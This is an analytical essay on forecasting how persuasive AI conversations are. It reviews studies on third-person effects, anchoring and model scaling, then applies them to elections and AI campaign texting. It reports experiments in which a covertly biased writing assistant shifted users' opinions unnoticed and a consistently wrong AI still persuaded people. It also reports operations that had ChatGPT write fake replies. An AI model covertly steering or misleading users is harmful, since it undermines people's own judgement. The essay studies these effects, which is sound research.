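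This sense of immunity can be reduced. In *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability* (2002), Sagarin, Cialdini and colleagues taught students to recognise advertisements that relied on authority figures without relevant expertise. The training made such advertisements less persuasive, and it worked best when the researchers first showed participants that they had just been fooled by one. Telling participants that they were vulnerable was less effective, presumably because each could assume the warning was meant for someone else.

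The experiment measured resistance to advertising, so it can't show that people make better forecasts once they stop feeling immune. It suggests that a general warning about bias will do little to help a forecaster who feels immune. That person would find it harder to dismiss a record of their own opinions before and after a conversation with an AI.

### What people notice about influence from AI

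Surveys about AI have found similar gaps between how people see themselves and how they see others. *I see a double-edged sword* (Chung, Kim and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,004 people in the United States about ChatGPT. On average, respondents expected to benefit from it more than others would and thought they were better able to use it critically, ethically and efficiently. The gap in perceived ability was related to how much respondents felt they knew about ChatGPT, but not to how much they actually knew.

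This result is about skill at using ChatGPT, which isn't the same as susceptibility to it, and the survey didn't measure how well anyone used it. It still matters for forecasters, because feeling that they understand AI may widen the gap they see between themselves and the public without making either estimate more accurate. In *Cognitive Load, Emotional Asymmetry, and the Third-Person Effect*, Chen and Chiu (2026) found a related pattern for health misinformation. People with higher AI literacy saw a larger difference between the misinformation's influence on others and on themselves. The difference was smaller among those who found the material mentally demanding, perhaps because the difficulty reminded them that they could be fooled too.

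Chung and colleagues also found that these beliefs are related to views on policy, as Davison's second claim suggests. People who thought themselves much more capable than others were less likely to support government regulation of ChatGPT and more likely to support teaching people to use it well. In older research, by contrast, people who thought others were more easily influenced tended to favour censorship.

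In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to favour one side. Its suggestions affected both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards, yet most users didn't notice that the assistant was biased. This fits the older finding that people notice little of the change in their own attitudes. A writing assistant's influence may be especially hard to notice because users feel they are expressing their own views.

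People can also respond differently when they believe they are talking to an AI rather than another person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes a series of experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to an AI, and others believed they were talking to another participant. A language model wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's initial view. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

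Tomaino's explanation is that people see little point in arguing with a machine. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than humans, and many said that it couldn't really hold an opinion or that its position was fixed in advance. People who don't argue miss a chance to think of objections. A forecaster might reasonably have expected people to be more guarded with a machine, so this is another case where intuition about other people's reactions can fail.

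It is unclear how far the result extends, because few people have strong feelings about when to exercise, and people might argue harder with an AI about abortion or a candidate they support. In an experiment by Boissin and colleagues, conversations reduced conspiracy beliefs whether participants thought their partner was an AI or a human expert. When people know they are talking to a chatbot, forecasters shouldn't lower their estimates of its persuasiveness much for distrust, but there isn't enough evidence to raise those estimates either.

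People may also fail to notice that an AI is unreliable. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants answer 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with an AI. One version always argued for the correct answer and another for the wrong one. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, the AI that was always right persuaded them 67% of the time and the one that was always wrong 21%. Without that feedback, the AI that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, about as often as the one that was always right.

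This looks worse than it is because the researchers chose hard questions. Students in an earlier test answered only 47% correctly, when guessing between the two options would average 50%. It is sensible to listen to a confident adviser on a question one can't answer. People generally know more about their own political preferences than about questions like these, and no feedback will ever show those preferences to be right or wrong.

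Jones and colleagues also provide some evidence about repeated use, which most experiments on AI persuasion leave out. If people came to trust an AI more as they used it, the effect of a first conversation would understate its later influence. In these experiments, trust began high and fell when people saw the AI make mistakes. That is a reason not to assume that influence will grow with every conversation, although five conversations can't represent years of daily use.

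None of these studies asked people to predict how much an AI would influence them and others, and then measured both effects. The expert survey on AI advice comes closest. Repeating Douglas and Sutton's experiments with a chatbot in place of the text would be simple, and would show whether people are still right about how much others are influenced when the persuasion happens in a conversation.

### Do forecasters overrate gullibility?

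Some researchers think that warnings about persuasion assume people are more gullible than they are. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that humans evolved to be careful about what they accept. If listeners had regularly believed things that harmed them, they would have stopped listening, and communication would have collapsed. People therefore compare a claim with what they already believe, judge whether its source is competent and well-intentioned, and weigh the arguments. Mercier concludes that attempts at mass persuasion usually fail when they contradict the audience's existing views, and that people reject good information more often than they accept bad information.

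For *People Believe Misinformation Is a Threat Because They Assume Others Are Gullible* (2023), Sacha Altay and Alberto Acerbi surveyed people in Britain and the United States to find out what distinguishes those who see misinformation as dangerous. The best predictor was the belief that other people are more vulnerable to it than oneself, especially distant people rather than friends and family.

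The surveys show where the worry about misinformation comes from but not whether it is exaggerated. People who think others are vulnerable could be right, and Douglas and Sutton's participants mostly were, at least for a text that everybody had read. Showing that the worry is excessive would require comparing the expected effect of misinformation with its actual effect.

Experiments with AI support parts of both positions. One chat can move opinions on a policy by more than 10 percentage points, so people aren't impervious to persuasion. Yet about half of the initial opponents still didn't support the policy afterwards, and eight weeks of hidden arguments had almost no effect. The smaller effects on support for well-known candidates also fit Mercier's view.

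Jones and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with Mercier's view that people are good at judging sources. Without feedback, people didn't notice that an AI was wrong every time. They adjusted quickly when they got feedback, so their caution seems to depend on having something to check the AI's claims against.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as gullible. Someone who changes their mind after a good argument is being reasonable, but still adds to the measured effect. A forecaster who accepts Mercier's view could therefore still predict a large effect for an AI that supplies many relevant facts. The view gives stronger grounds for a low forecast when the AI has weak arguments, when the audience already knows the subject well, or when people can easily check the AI's claims.

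### Estimating self, others and a measured group separately

A forecaster can keep these judgements separate by writing each one down, using the same message and scale for all of them. For example, she might want to predict how much a ten-minute chat with an AI will change British adults' views on a policy.

1. She writes down her own agreement on a scale from 0 to 100, has the conversation and rates the policy again without looking at her first answer. The difference is her own change. She also re-rates a few policies that she hasn't discussed, because her answers may drift anyway.
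2. Before checking the difference, she writes down what she thinks it will be. This tests how much of her own change she notices.
3. She estimates the average rating that British adults would give before and after the same conversation. Two ratings are better than a question about how "influenced" people would be, because they give a change in percentage points. She adds a guess about how many people wouldn't move at all, which separates the average person from the typical one.
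4. She looks up the effect that an experiment found in a comparable group, with a control group and the same kind of conversation. She does this last, so that the published number can't influence her own estimates.

Her record for one policy might look like this.

| Quantity | Estimate | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Change in herself | 1 pp | 5 pp |
| Average change in others | 8 pp | 13.9 pp |

She noticed a fifth of her own change and underestimated the effect on others by about 6 points. She can't tell from one policy whether she usually makes these errors, because her own ratings are noisy and the policy may be unusual. After ten or more policies, she can see whether her estimates for others are usually too low, usually too high, or wrong in both directions with no pattern. Even if she records her own change perfectly, it shouldn't replace the measured effect in the forecast, because she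 is one person and probably knows more about AI persuasion than most of the people she is predicting.

If the AI will ask people to do something, the forecaster also needs to estimate what share of people will start the conversation and what share of those will agree. She should make both estimates for the exact channel the AI will use, and then for a different one, such as a canvasser at the door. Students in the email experiment gave nearly the same answer for both channels, so if her estimates for the two channels are also similar, she should look for actual response rates before going any further.

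## Choosing a starting number and a range

A forecaster can guard against anchoring, the pull of a starting number on a later estimate, by writing down her own estimate before looking up the published effect. She still needs a starting number, and for the effect of one conversation with an AI, the obvious ones range from about 1 percentage point to about 12. Psychologists have studied anchoring for fifty years, mostly with general-knowledge questions and prices. Nobody seems to have tested whether different starting numbers change people's forecasts of AI persuasion, so its effect on those forecasts is an inference from other research.

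### How a number pulls an estimate

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, describe the best-known demonstration that a starting number affects people's estimates. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants. Participants said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people whose number was 10 and 45% among people whose number was 65. Paying participants for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

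People can also anchor on a number they produce themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. The median estimate was 512 when the numbers were shown in ascending order and 2,250 when they were shown in descending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students had apparently multiplied the first few numbers and then didn't raise the result enough.

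Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people adjust away from the starting number but stop too soon. *Anchoring Revisited* lists three other explanations. People may assume that an experimenter would only mention a number close to the truth. A large number may bring other large numbers to mind. Or people may recall evidence selectively. For example, someone asked whether Germany's average temperature is above or below 20°C might consider whether it could be 20°C, think of warm days, and base the estimate on those.

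Selective recall has the most support when an experimenter supplies the number. *Anchoring in Numeric Judgments of Visual Stimuli* cites studies of the standard task that found no sign of adjustment. But adjustment seems to matter too, perhaps mainly when people choose their own starting point. *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* describes an experiment in which mentally depleted people adjusted less. *Individual Differences in Anchoring Effect* (Teovanović, 2019) also presents evidence that people adjust too little, based on differences in their intelligence and reflectiveness.

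Anchoring is a real effect, whatever its cause. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues repeated four anchoring questions with 6,344 participants across 36 samples, and all four produced anchoring in every sample. The effects were larger than the original study's, although the two designs differed too much for a direct comparison. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effects, found an average effect of 0.83 standard deviations, which remained large after correction for publication bias. The effect was smaller or absent for numbers that people just happened to see. *Anchoring in economics*, which covers 53 studies, found that anchors also have less effect on what people will pay or accept for goods than early studies suggested. A forecaster should therefore worry most about a number that the question asks her to consider, such as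 the 5 in "Will the effect exceed 5 points?".

Anchoring can also inflate forecasts of outcomes that depend on several steps. Tversky and Kahneman found that people overestimate the chance that every event in a series will happen, probably because they start from the chance of a single event. If an AI campaign depends on four independent steps, each with a 70% chance of success, the chance that all four succeed is only 24%.

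### Starting from oneself

When people judge someone else's reaction, their own is a convenient starting point. Epley and colleagues (2004), in *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment*, propose that people start from their own perception, adjust for how others differ, and stop once they reach a plausible answer. In their experiments, participants' estimates of others' perceptions were closer to their own perceptions under time pressure and further from them when accuracy was rewarded.

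These experiments tested perception, but the same process would distort a forecast of how easily other people are persuaded. Suppose a forecaster thinks a chat with an AI moved her by 1 percentage point, and the average person moves by 13. If she starts from 1 and adjusts only halfway to 13, she will forecast 7. Someone who felt the same chat had changed their mind completely would forecast too high. Because people notice little of their own attitude change, forecasts that are too low should be more common.

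The evidence on persuasion only partly fits this prediction. Douglas and Sutton's participants underestimated how much they themselves had changed but judged the change in their classmates fairly accurately. They may have started from their estimate for themselves and adjusted it far enough, or they may have started from a general belief about how persuasive such texts are.

### When larger models stopped helping

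A trend can be an anchor too. In 2024, researchers had good reason to think that AI persuasion was levelling off. For *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 language models write 720 messages of about 200 words on ten American policy issues, then tested the messages on 25,982 people. The models ranged from 70 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to an assumed 300 billion.

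A message from a model of average size moved readers by 5.8 percentage points. The two largest models, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, weren't significantly more persuasive than one with 7 billion parameters, probably because a short message only has to be readable, stay on topic and argue for the assigned side. The largest models already did this every time, and size no longer predicted persuasiveness once the researchers adjusted for how often each model did it. They cautioned that some other difference between the models could explain the pattern.

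Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) then extrapolated from these measurements to estimate how persuasive still larger models would be. The journal version, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, compares several curves. The best-fitting one implied that a model with 3 trillion parameters would be less than 1 point more persuasive than one with 300 billion, and a model with 30 trillion only 1.25 points more. A power law implied a gain of perhaps 5 points. The two curves had nearly the same error, 1.40 and 1.51, when used to predict the results of models left out of the calculation. Other measures favoured the flatter curve more clearly, but the data couldn't rule out continued growth.

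In the 2024 version, the researchers predicted "an imminent ceiling" for static messages. In the journal version, they wrote more cautiously that researchers "may soon reach an effective ceiling". They warned in both that conversation or training for persuasion could produce larger effects. Bocconi University, where one of them worked, asked in its article about the study whether there was a "persuasive ceiling", and repeated the warning. Anyone who took the result as a limit on AI persuasion in general was therefore extrapolating further than the researchers had.

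That broader extrapolation soon failed. In their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversation was more persuasive than a static message by 2.9 points for GPT-4o and 3.6 for GPT-4.5. In the same study, picking the most persuasive reply added 2.3 points for open models but only about 0.6 for commercial ones. By 2026, AI conversations moved opinions by 13.9 points, more than the ceiling of about 12 that the single-message study had estimated for models not trained to persuade.

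The narrower finding, that size alone brings little, has held up better. Among the commercial models in the 2025 study, the estimated gain from ten times more computing power was 0.3 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 1.9. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o, at 11.8 points, beat both GPT-4.5 (10.5) and Grok 3 (9.1), although researchers think both are considerably larger. A forecast based on the curve behind that finding would still have been too low, because the curve held the format constant, while developers and experimenters changed it.

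However, the rise from 5.8 to 13.9 points doesn't isolate the benefit of conversation, because the later experiments also used newer models, British participants and issues that the debaters had picked.

### An out-of-date baseline

A starting number can also be wrong because it is old. The AI Digest survey listed $4.7 billion as the current combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Epoch AI points out that this number relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, months before the survey opened. The combined figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was $16 billion, far below the actual $30.4 billion.

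Epoch thinks this explains only part of the error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold. Tripling the current baseline of $6.4 billion would have given a forecast of $19.2 billion and removed $3.2 billion of the $14.4 billion error, or 22%. The median forecast was 3.4 times the supplied figure. Applying that multiple to $6.4 billion would have given $21.8 billion and removed 40% of the error. Either way, most of the error came from underestimating growth.

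Epoch also considered whether respondents had confused annualised revenue with total revenue for the year. Of the 33 who explained their forecasts, nine clearly meant annualised revenue and two the full year. The other 22 explanations were too vague to classify, so confusion may have contributed a little.

Here people calculated from an old number, which isn't quite the same as anchoring. Showing anchoring would have required randomly assigning respondents different baselines. An old baseline also doesn't always make forecasts too low. In the same survey, the supplied score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, was 55% until the organisers updated it to 71.7%. Some respondents reasoned from the lower number, but the median forecast was 88%, above the actual result of 80.9%.

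For AI persuasion, the equivalent precaution is to check when an experiment took place and which models it used, not just its publication date. The single-message study appeared in a journal in March 2025, but its data were from spring 2024.

### One conversation, four anchors

Suppose a forecaster wants to predict how far a roughly ten-minute conversation with an AI will move British adults' views on a policy, measured immediately afterwards on a scale from 0 to 100. She knows how the elite debaters did in the 2026 experiments but not how AI did. She considers four possible starting numbers.

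Political advertising gives the lowest starting number. In *The Small Effects of Political Advertising* (2020), Coppock, Hill and Vavreck report that advertisements from the 2016 American presidential campaign changed ratings of candidates by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, or roughly 1 percentage point. Those advertisements were about famous candidates, so a forecaster needs to adjust the number a lot to predict the effect of a conversation with an AI about a policy, and there is little evidence on how large the adjustment should be.

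A static message from an AI is closer to what she wants to predict. Stanford HAI's *AI’s Powers of Political Persuasion* (2023) had already reported that messages by GPT-3 moved readers by a few points, about as much as messages by people did. The 5.8 points from the larger 2024 experiment is a better starting number, and the 2025 study shows how much a conversation adds.

A reasonable forecast for AI can exceed the human debaters' 8.3 points, even though AI is trained on human writing and the meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues found no difference between AI and people. A debater's effect depends partly on how fast a person can type, which doesn't limit an AI.

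The closest match is last year's model, GPT-4o. Its 11.8 points were measured on the same scale and came from conversations with British adults about political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

| Anchor | Starting number | Adjustment | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political advertisement | 1 pp | A guess, for an easier subject and far more information | 5 pp |
| Static AI message | 5.8 pp | 41% to 52% more for a conversation | 8.5 pp |
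| Elite debaters | 8.3 pp | None, if AI only matches people | 8.3 pp |
| Last year's model | 11.8 pp | 2 points for an instruction to supply facts, 1 for newer models | 14.8 pp |

The simple average of the four estimates is 9.2 points, or 6.7 without the adjustments. Last year's model resembles the target most, so the forecaster might give its estimate half the weight and divide the rest equally among the other three, which gives 11.0 points.

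Hackenburg and colleagues measured 13.9 points, in conversations with a median length of 14 minutes. All three averages are too low, while the estimate from last year's model alone misses by only 0.9 points. None of the other three anchors comes from a recent AI in a conversation, so they all lead to estimates that are too low, and averaging helped little. The adjustments look easier in hindsight than they were, so the example's success with one anchor isn't evidence that the method works. But the forecaster could have known in advance which anchor was most similar to the experiment she was predicting.

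### Setting the range

People's ranges tend to be too narrow, and Tversky and Kahneman thought anchoring was partly responsible. Someone who starts from a best guess and adjusts up and down to set a range will adjust too little in both directions. In most of the studies they reviewed, about 30% of true values fell outside ranges that should have excluded only 2%. Experts made the same mistake, and rewarding good calibration didn't eliminate it.

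If the forecaster adds and subtracts what feels like enough, she might put a 90% range of 9 to 13 around her estimate of 11 points. The range would be more defensible if she based each end on evidence. At the low end, Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one, so a conversation might move people no more than the 5.8 points a static message does, and slightly less on difficult issues. At the high end, the 2025 study estimated that the best combination of methods would move people by 15.9 points, and newer models might add a couple more. That suggests a range of 5 to 18.

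Only the wider range contains the measured 13.9 points. Under a scoring rule that penalizes both width and missing the result, the wider range scores 13 and the narrower one 22, where lower is better. If the pooled estimate of about 12.9 points were used instead, the narrower range would contain it and score 4. The forecasting question should therefore specify which estimate counts.

### Remedies with experimental support

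None of the experiments on remedies used forecasts of AI persuasion, and some tested several techniques at once. They still give a forecaster reasons to prefer some habits to others.

Considering the opposite has the most direct support as a remedy for anchoring. In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (2000), Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer asked car experts to value a used car after hearing a high or a low price. Experts who first gave reasons why that price might be wrong were less affected by it. We would expect this if anchoring works by selective recall, because giving those reasons brings neglected evidence to mind. A forecaster who starts from the debaters' 8.3 points could ask why AI might reach 15, and would probably think of its speed. She should also ask why it might reach only 3, so that she doesn't replace one bias with another.

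Using several reference classes, or groups of similar past cases, has less direct support. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang et al., 2016) found that a short training course improved geopolitical forecasts. The course taught people to look for comparable cases, average estimates and avoid common biases, so it is uncertain how much each technique helped. For AI persuasion, the classes should include at least one experiment with a recent model in the same format as the one being forecast, because classes that all predate conversational AI would not correct the main error, however varied they were.

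Averaging several people's independent estimates also helps, as the experiment on motivation showed. One person can get some of the same benefit by averaging two estimates of their own. In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, Herzog and Hertwig (2009) asked people to assume their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, and make a second estimate. The average of the two was more accurate than the first, though averaging the first with another person's estimate helped more.

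Changing the question can improve ranges. Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment in which one group named values that should have had a 10% chance of falling on the wrong side of the truth. The values fell on the wrong side 24% of the time. A second group saw the first group's typical values and estimated the chances instead. They gave an average of 34% to events that happened 26% of the time, so they were too cautious, but their error was smaller than the first group's overconfidence. Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates*, also found that people give better ranges when asked for the low end and the high end in separate questions.

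The forecaster can combine these approaches. Before settling on a best guess, she can pick several values, such as 3, 6, 10, 15 and 20 points, and write down the chance that the effect exceeds each one. If she gives a 12% chance to more than 15 points and a 2% chance to more than 20, the top of her 90% range lies between 15 and 20 points. If her original range stopped at 13, she should widen it or explain what she knows that rules out 14.

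## From an effect in a study to an effect on an election

An AI that moves opinions by 13 percentage points in conversations with paid participants might move an electorate by a few hundredths of a point, because so few voters will have that conversation. People who warned about AI and the 2024 elections focused mostly on what AI could produce, and much less on how many voters would give it their attention. The record since then, including the American midterms of November 2026, has so far been consistent with a small effect. But election results are too coarse a measure to show how persuasive AI is when voters do talk to it.

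### Warnings and forecasts about 2024

A forecast states that something will happen, or how likely it is, and so can turn out to be wrong, whereas a warning states only that it could happen. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni gave both in an Associated Press article that Fortune carried in December 2023. He warned that people "could see" a candidate like President Biden being rushed to hospital in a fake. He also made a forecast, "I expect a tsunami of misinformation", though he added that he couldn't prove it and hoped to be wrong. In the same article, the misinformation researcher Kate Starbird thought the stage was set for 2024 to be worse than 2020, but she was talking about layoffs at social media companies, so her remark doesn't belong in a record of forecasts about AI.

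Others used stronger language. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, a review of the predictions and the evidence, quote one that foresaw a "tech-enabled Armageddon". They also cite surveys in which 84% of people in eight countries were concerned about AI-made fake content, and 79% of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about large-scale manipulation of public opinion. These figures don't show how likely respondents thought harm was, since someone who sees a 5% chance of a stolen election can reasonably be extremely concerned.

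None of these statements included a probability or a number of votes, so nobody can give them a Brier score. Many weren't about votes at all, and misinformation could spread widely without changing any. A more recent Marist University poll has the same problem. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026) reports that in March 2026, 85% of Americans thought AI-generated political content would spread misinformation about the midterms, a prediction that one misleading video would be enough to fulfill.

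Some people did expect little to happen. Simon and other researchers argued in 2023 that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown. In July 2024 Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote that it had so far "proved remarkably hard to fool huge swathes of voters with deepfakes", according to The Daily Beast's *Deepfakes haven’t destroyed democracy*. What happened was closer to what these sceptics expected, but they didn't give numerical forecasts either.

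### What happened in 2024

Researchers who looked for an effect of AI on the 2024 elections found very little. Vice's *Did AI deepfakes change the 2024 US election?* (2024) reports that the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, found almost no evidence that AI had affected that year's European elections. Simon and Altay concluded that politicians' willingness to mislead mattered far more than AI did. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI’s impact on elections* describes a consensus that few people used AI to deceive American voters, but warns that the evidence is partial because nobody has a full record of how campaigns used AI.

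Counting AI content can also exaggerate the problem. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We looked at 78 election deepfakes* includes a Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis and openly used a clone of it to talk to voters. In Indonesia, the Golkar party posted a video of an AI version of Suharto, the dictator who died in 2008, endorsing its candidates. Suharto's son-in-law, whom Golkar supported, soon won the presidency (NPR, 2024), but without a comparison group nobody can tell whether the video won him any votes.

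People may have acted on the warnings, so the quiet outcome doesn't prove that the warnings were foolish. Experts told PolitiFact for *Not the AI election* that new laws and safeguards had limited the harm. Meta, for instance, required advertisers to disclose the use of AI in political ads. A forecaster can allow for this by giving two probabilities, one with the safeguards and one without, although only one can be scored.

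Campaigns also bought hardly any AI advertising in 2024. They spent $187 million on it in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). The 2024 figure was therefore at most about $62,000, in an election cycle that cost over $15 billion. Anyone who predicted that AI ads would sway the 2024 election was wrong about how soon campaigns would use them, however persuasive the ads might have been.

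Some observers had predicted a "liar's dividend", in which fear of fakes lets people dismiss real evidence, and this did appear in 2024. A viral claim held that photographs of crowds at Kamala Harris's rally were AI fakes, though thousands of people had been there (Atlantic Council, 2024). In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), the legal scholar Nate Persily says he worries more about this effect than about fakes that fool people. A forecast of it would need its own measure, such as how many people reject a genuine photograph, because a measure of votes could miss it.

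### Why campaigns change so few votes

Simon and Altay blame the failed predictions on mistaken beliefs about persuasion, including that other people are gullible. Most voters come to an election with a party loyalty, which filters what they hear. They already receive more political messages than they can take in, so attention is, in Simon and Altay's words, "the main bottleneck". The internet was also full of false stories before AI, and the people who read most of them go looking for them, so producing more doesn't necessarily increase the audience.

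Their evidence comes mostly from field experiments on ordinary campaigning:

- A 2017 meta-analysis by Kalla and Broockman combined 40 experiments and put the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on candidate choice in American general elections at zero. Nine new experiments on personal contact also averaged zero.
- Another team showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months. This had a small effect on who turned out to vote.
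- A third team removed political advertisements from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election. They found no effect on turnout or on views of the candidates.

The result for personal contact is the most relevant to AI, because canvassers, like chatbots, hold conversations. It suggests that a conversation alone rarely overcomes party loyalty, which fits the small effects that chatbots had on support for American presidential candidates. In paid experiments, AI shifted opinions roughly twice as far as professional canvassers did. If canvassing has no effect, doubling its effect would change nothing, but an average of zero across noisy experiments could hide an effect of a fraction of a point.

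Simon and Altay wrote in their July 2025 review that language models weren't necessarily more persuasive than the best existing messages. Since the 2026 experiments, that claim no longer holds for text conversations, but the review's argument about attention doesn't depend on it.

### AI advertising in the 2026 midterms

The spending figures for 2026 come from the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks American political advertising. It published its first count in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) and a larger one in *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026) gives the October count. Tadepalli attributes the last figure, $187 million, to the group's release of 29 October.

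| Count | AI advertisements found | Spending on them |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | 33 | At least $19.7 million |
| Early September | 164 | Just under $80 million |
| Mid-October | 220 | At least $137 million |
| Late October | – | At least $187 million |

These are minimum figures. The group followed news reports, searched for disclaimers and watched for deepfakes. By September it was also looking for other AI visuals, so some of the growth may reflect a wider search. Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) reports that more than 70% of the AI videos had no disclaimer, so searching for disclaimers misses most of them. Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) puts total ad spending for the cycle at more than $7 billion by late October, so the AI ads that researchers identified made up less than 3% of it.

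Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the AI advertisements, and Republicans lost heavily. James Talarico, a Democrat and one of the year's most deepfaked candidates, won the Senate race in Texas. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reports that Republican strategists think campaigns are still learning how to use AI.

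His victory is weak evidence about AI, because he might have won by more without the deepfakes. Only 27% of advertising money in that race favoured the Democrats in early October, and 33% later in the month. Republicans and their allies lost despite buying roughly twice as much advertising overall. If their loss showed that AI advertisements don't work, it would also show that advertising in general doesn't work.

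An AI advertisement should be compared with the ordinary one the campaign would otherwise have run. AI mainly makes videos cheaper to produce. Unless it also makes them more persuasive or gets them in front of more people, replacing ordinary advertisements with AI ones shouldn't change many votes, however much campaigns spend on showing them.

### From a text message to a changed vote

Some campaigns also used AI in conversations with voters, and conversation is where it has done best in experiments. A person usually writes the first text message to a voter, and a chatbot takes over if the voter replies, according to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026). Republicans adopted this faster, but some Democrats used it too. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes Ace Parsi, a congressional candidate in West Virginia who is "personally pretty against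 AI" but decided to use it.

Tadepalli, citing CBS News, reports that 1.7% of the voters one campaign targeted replied to its chatbot, and that 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. A forecaster can use these figures to estimate what a campaign that targets a million voters might achieve.

1. Of the million, 17,000 reply.
2. Of those, 1,700 to 3,400 stay in the conversation.
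3. Suppose each of them moves by an average of 12.9 percentage points towards the campaign's position, as participants did in the paid experiments.
4. Spread across the million, that is an average shift of 0.02 to 0.04 points.
5. After 5 to 10 months, when the effect in the experiments had fallen to 1.9 points, the average shift is 0.003 to 0.006 points.

The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others as they were.

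| Assumption | Average shift across the million |
|---|---|
| As above, straight after the conversation | 0.02 to 0.04 pp |
| 10% reply instead of 1.7% | 0.13 to 0.26 pp |
| Everyone who replies stays engaged | 0.22 pp |
| The subject is a famous presidential candidate, with a shift of 1.5 points | 0.003 to 0.005 pp |
| The AI is twice as persuasive | 0.04 to 0.09 pp |
| Everyone has the conversation, as in a paid experiment | 12.9 pp |

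Reach matters most. In this example, low reach cuts the effect by a factor of roughly 300 to 600, while the passing of several months cuts it by a factor of about 7. Estimating the reply rate is therefore a better use of a forecaster's time than deciding whether the AI's effect is 11 or 14 points.

The reply rate is also uncertain. A partner at Vector Political, a firm that sells AI texting, told NPR that 5% to 10% of people respond and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. He also said the firm had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred texts. Both statements can be true if each voter received roughly five to ten texts. Confusing a per-person rate with a per-message rate could therefore change a forecast by a factor of ten.

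AI doesn't seem to help much with getting people to respond in the first place. In 2024 the company Civox made hundreds of thousands of automated calls for about a dozen campaigns. It said that fewer than 10% of people picked up robocalls, whether the voice was AI or human, according to The New York Times' *The year of the AI election that wasn’t* (2024). In one candidate's campaign, most people hung up within seconds.

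The other assumptions could make the estimate too high or too low. People who keep texting a campaign may already support it, which leaves less room to persuade them. A chatbot limited to short texts should also persuade less. On the other hand, the calculation counts someone who leaves after 20 minutes as unmoved, although conversations in the debater experiments typically lasted only 14 minutes. It also ignores persuaded voters who persuade their friends, and opponents who text the same people.

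Even a lasting change of attitude may not change a vote. Someone who moves from 20 to 33 on a scale of support from 0 to 100 is still opposed and will probably vote as before. Others who move may not vote at all, or may care more about another issue. If each one-point shift in attitude moved the vote by one percentage point, a shift of 0.04 points would change 400 votes in a million, enough to decide only an extremely close race. The real ratio is probably lower, and nobody seems to have measured it for conversations with AI.

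### Influence operations

Foreign governments and others who secretly try to influence politics also struggle to get attention. OpenAI has published reports since 2024 on operations that used its models. According to Tadepalli, the first report covered five operations, and none scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Many operations got no replies from anyone else, so they had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts.

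OpenAI can report only the operations that it catches, and the most successful ones may be harder to detect. The first report also describes the models and tactics of 2024. Still, it is some of the only evidence on what determined propagandists did with AI, and they struggled to find an audience. Reports like this can't show how persuasive the posts were to the few people who read them.

### The dispute over influence outside studies

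The researchers who ran the contest with the debaters consider it settled that AI can out-persuade humans in conversation. They say the open question is "how, where, and on whose behalf" people will use it (quoted in Clark 2026, *Import AI 462*). Tadepalli answers that the skill hasn't carried over to the real world. Linch thinks this is probably true, with moderate uncertainty. Both point to how little successful AI persuasion is visible there.

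They argue both that AI has changed few votes so far and that it persuades less effectively outside studies, even when people listen. The evidence on reach supports the first claim well. Tadepalli gives good reasons to expect the second, since participants in experiments volunteer their attention and treat the AI as a trusted source by default. But the lack of visible influence is little evidence for the second claim, because even a very persuasive AI would have little visible influence if it reached few people.

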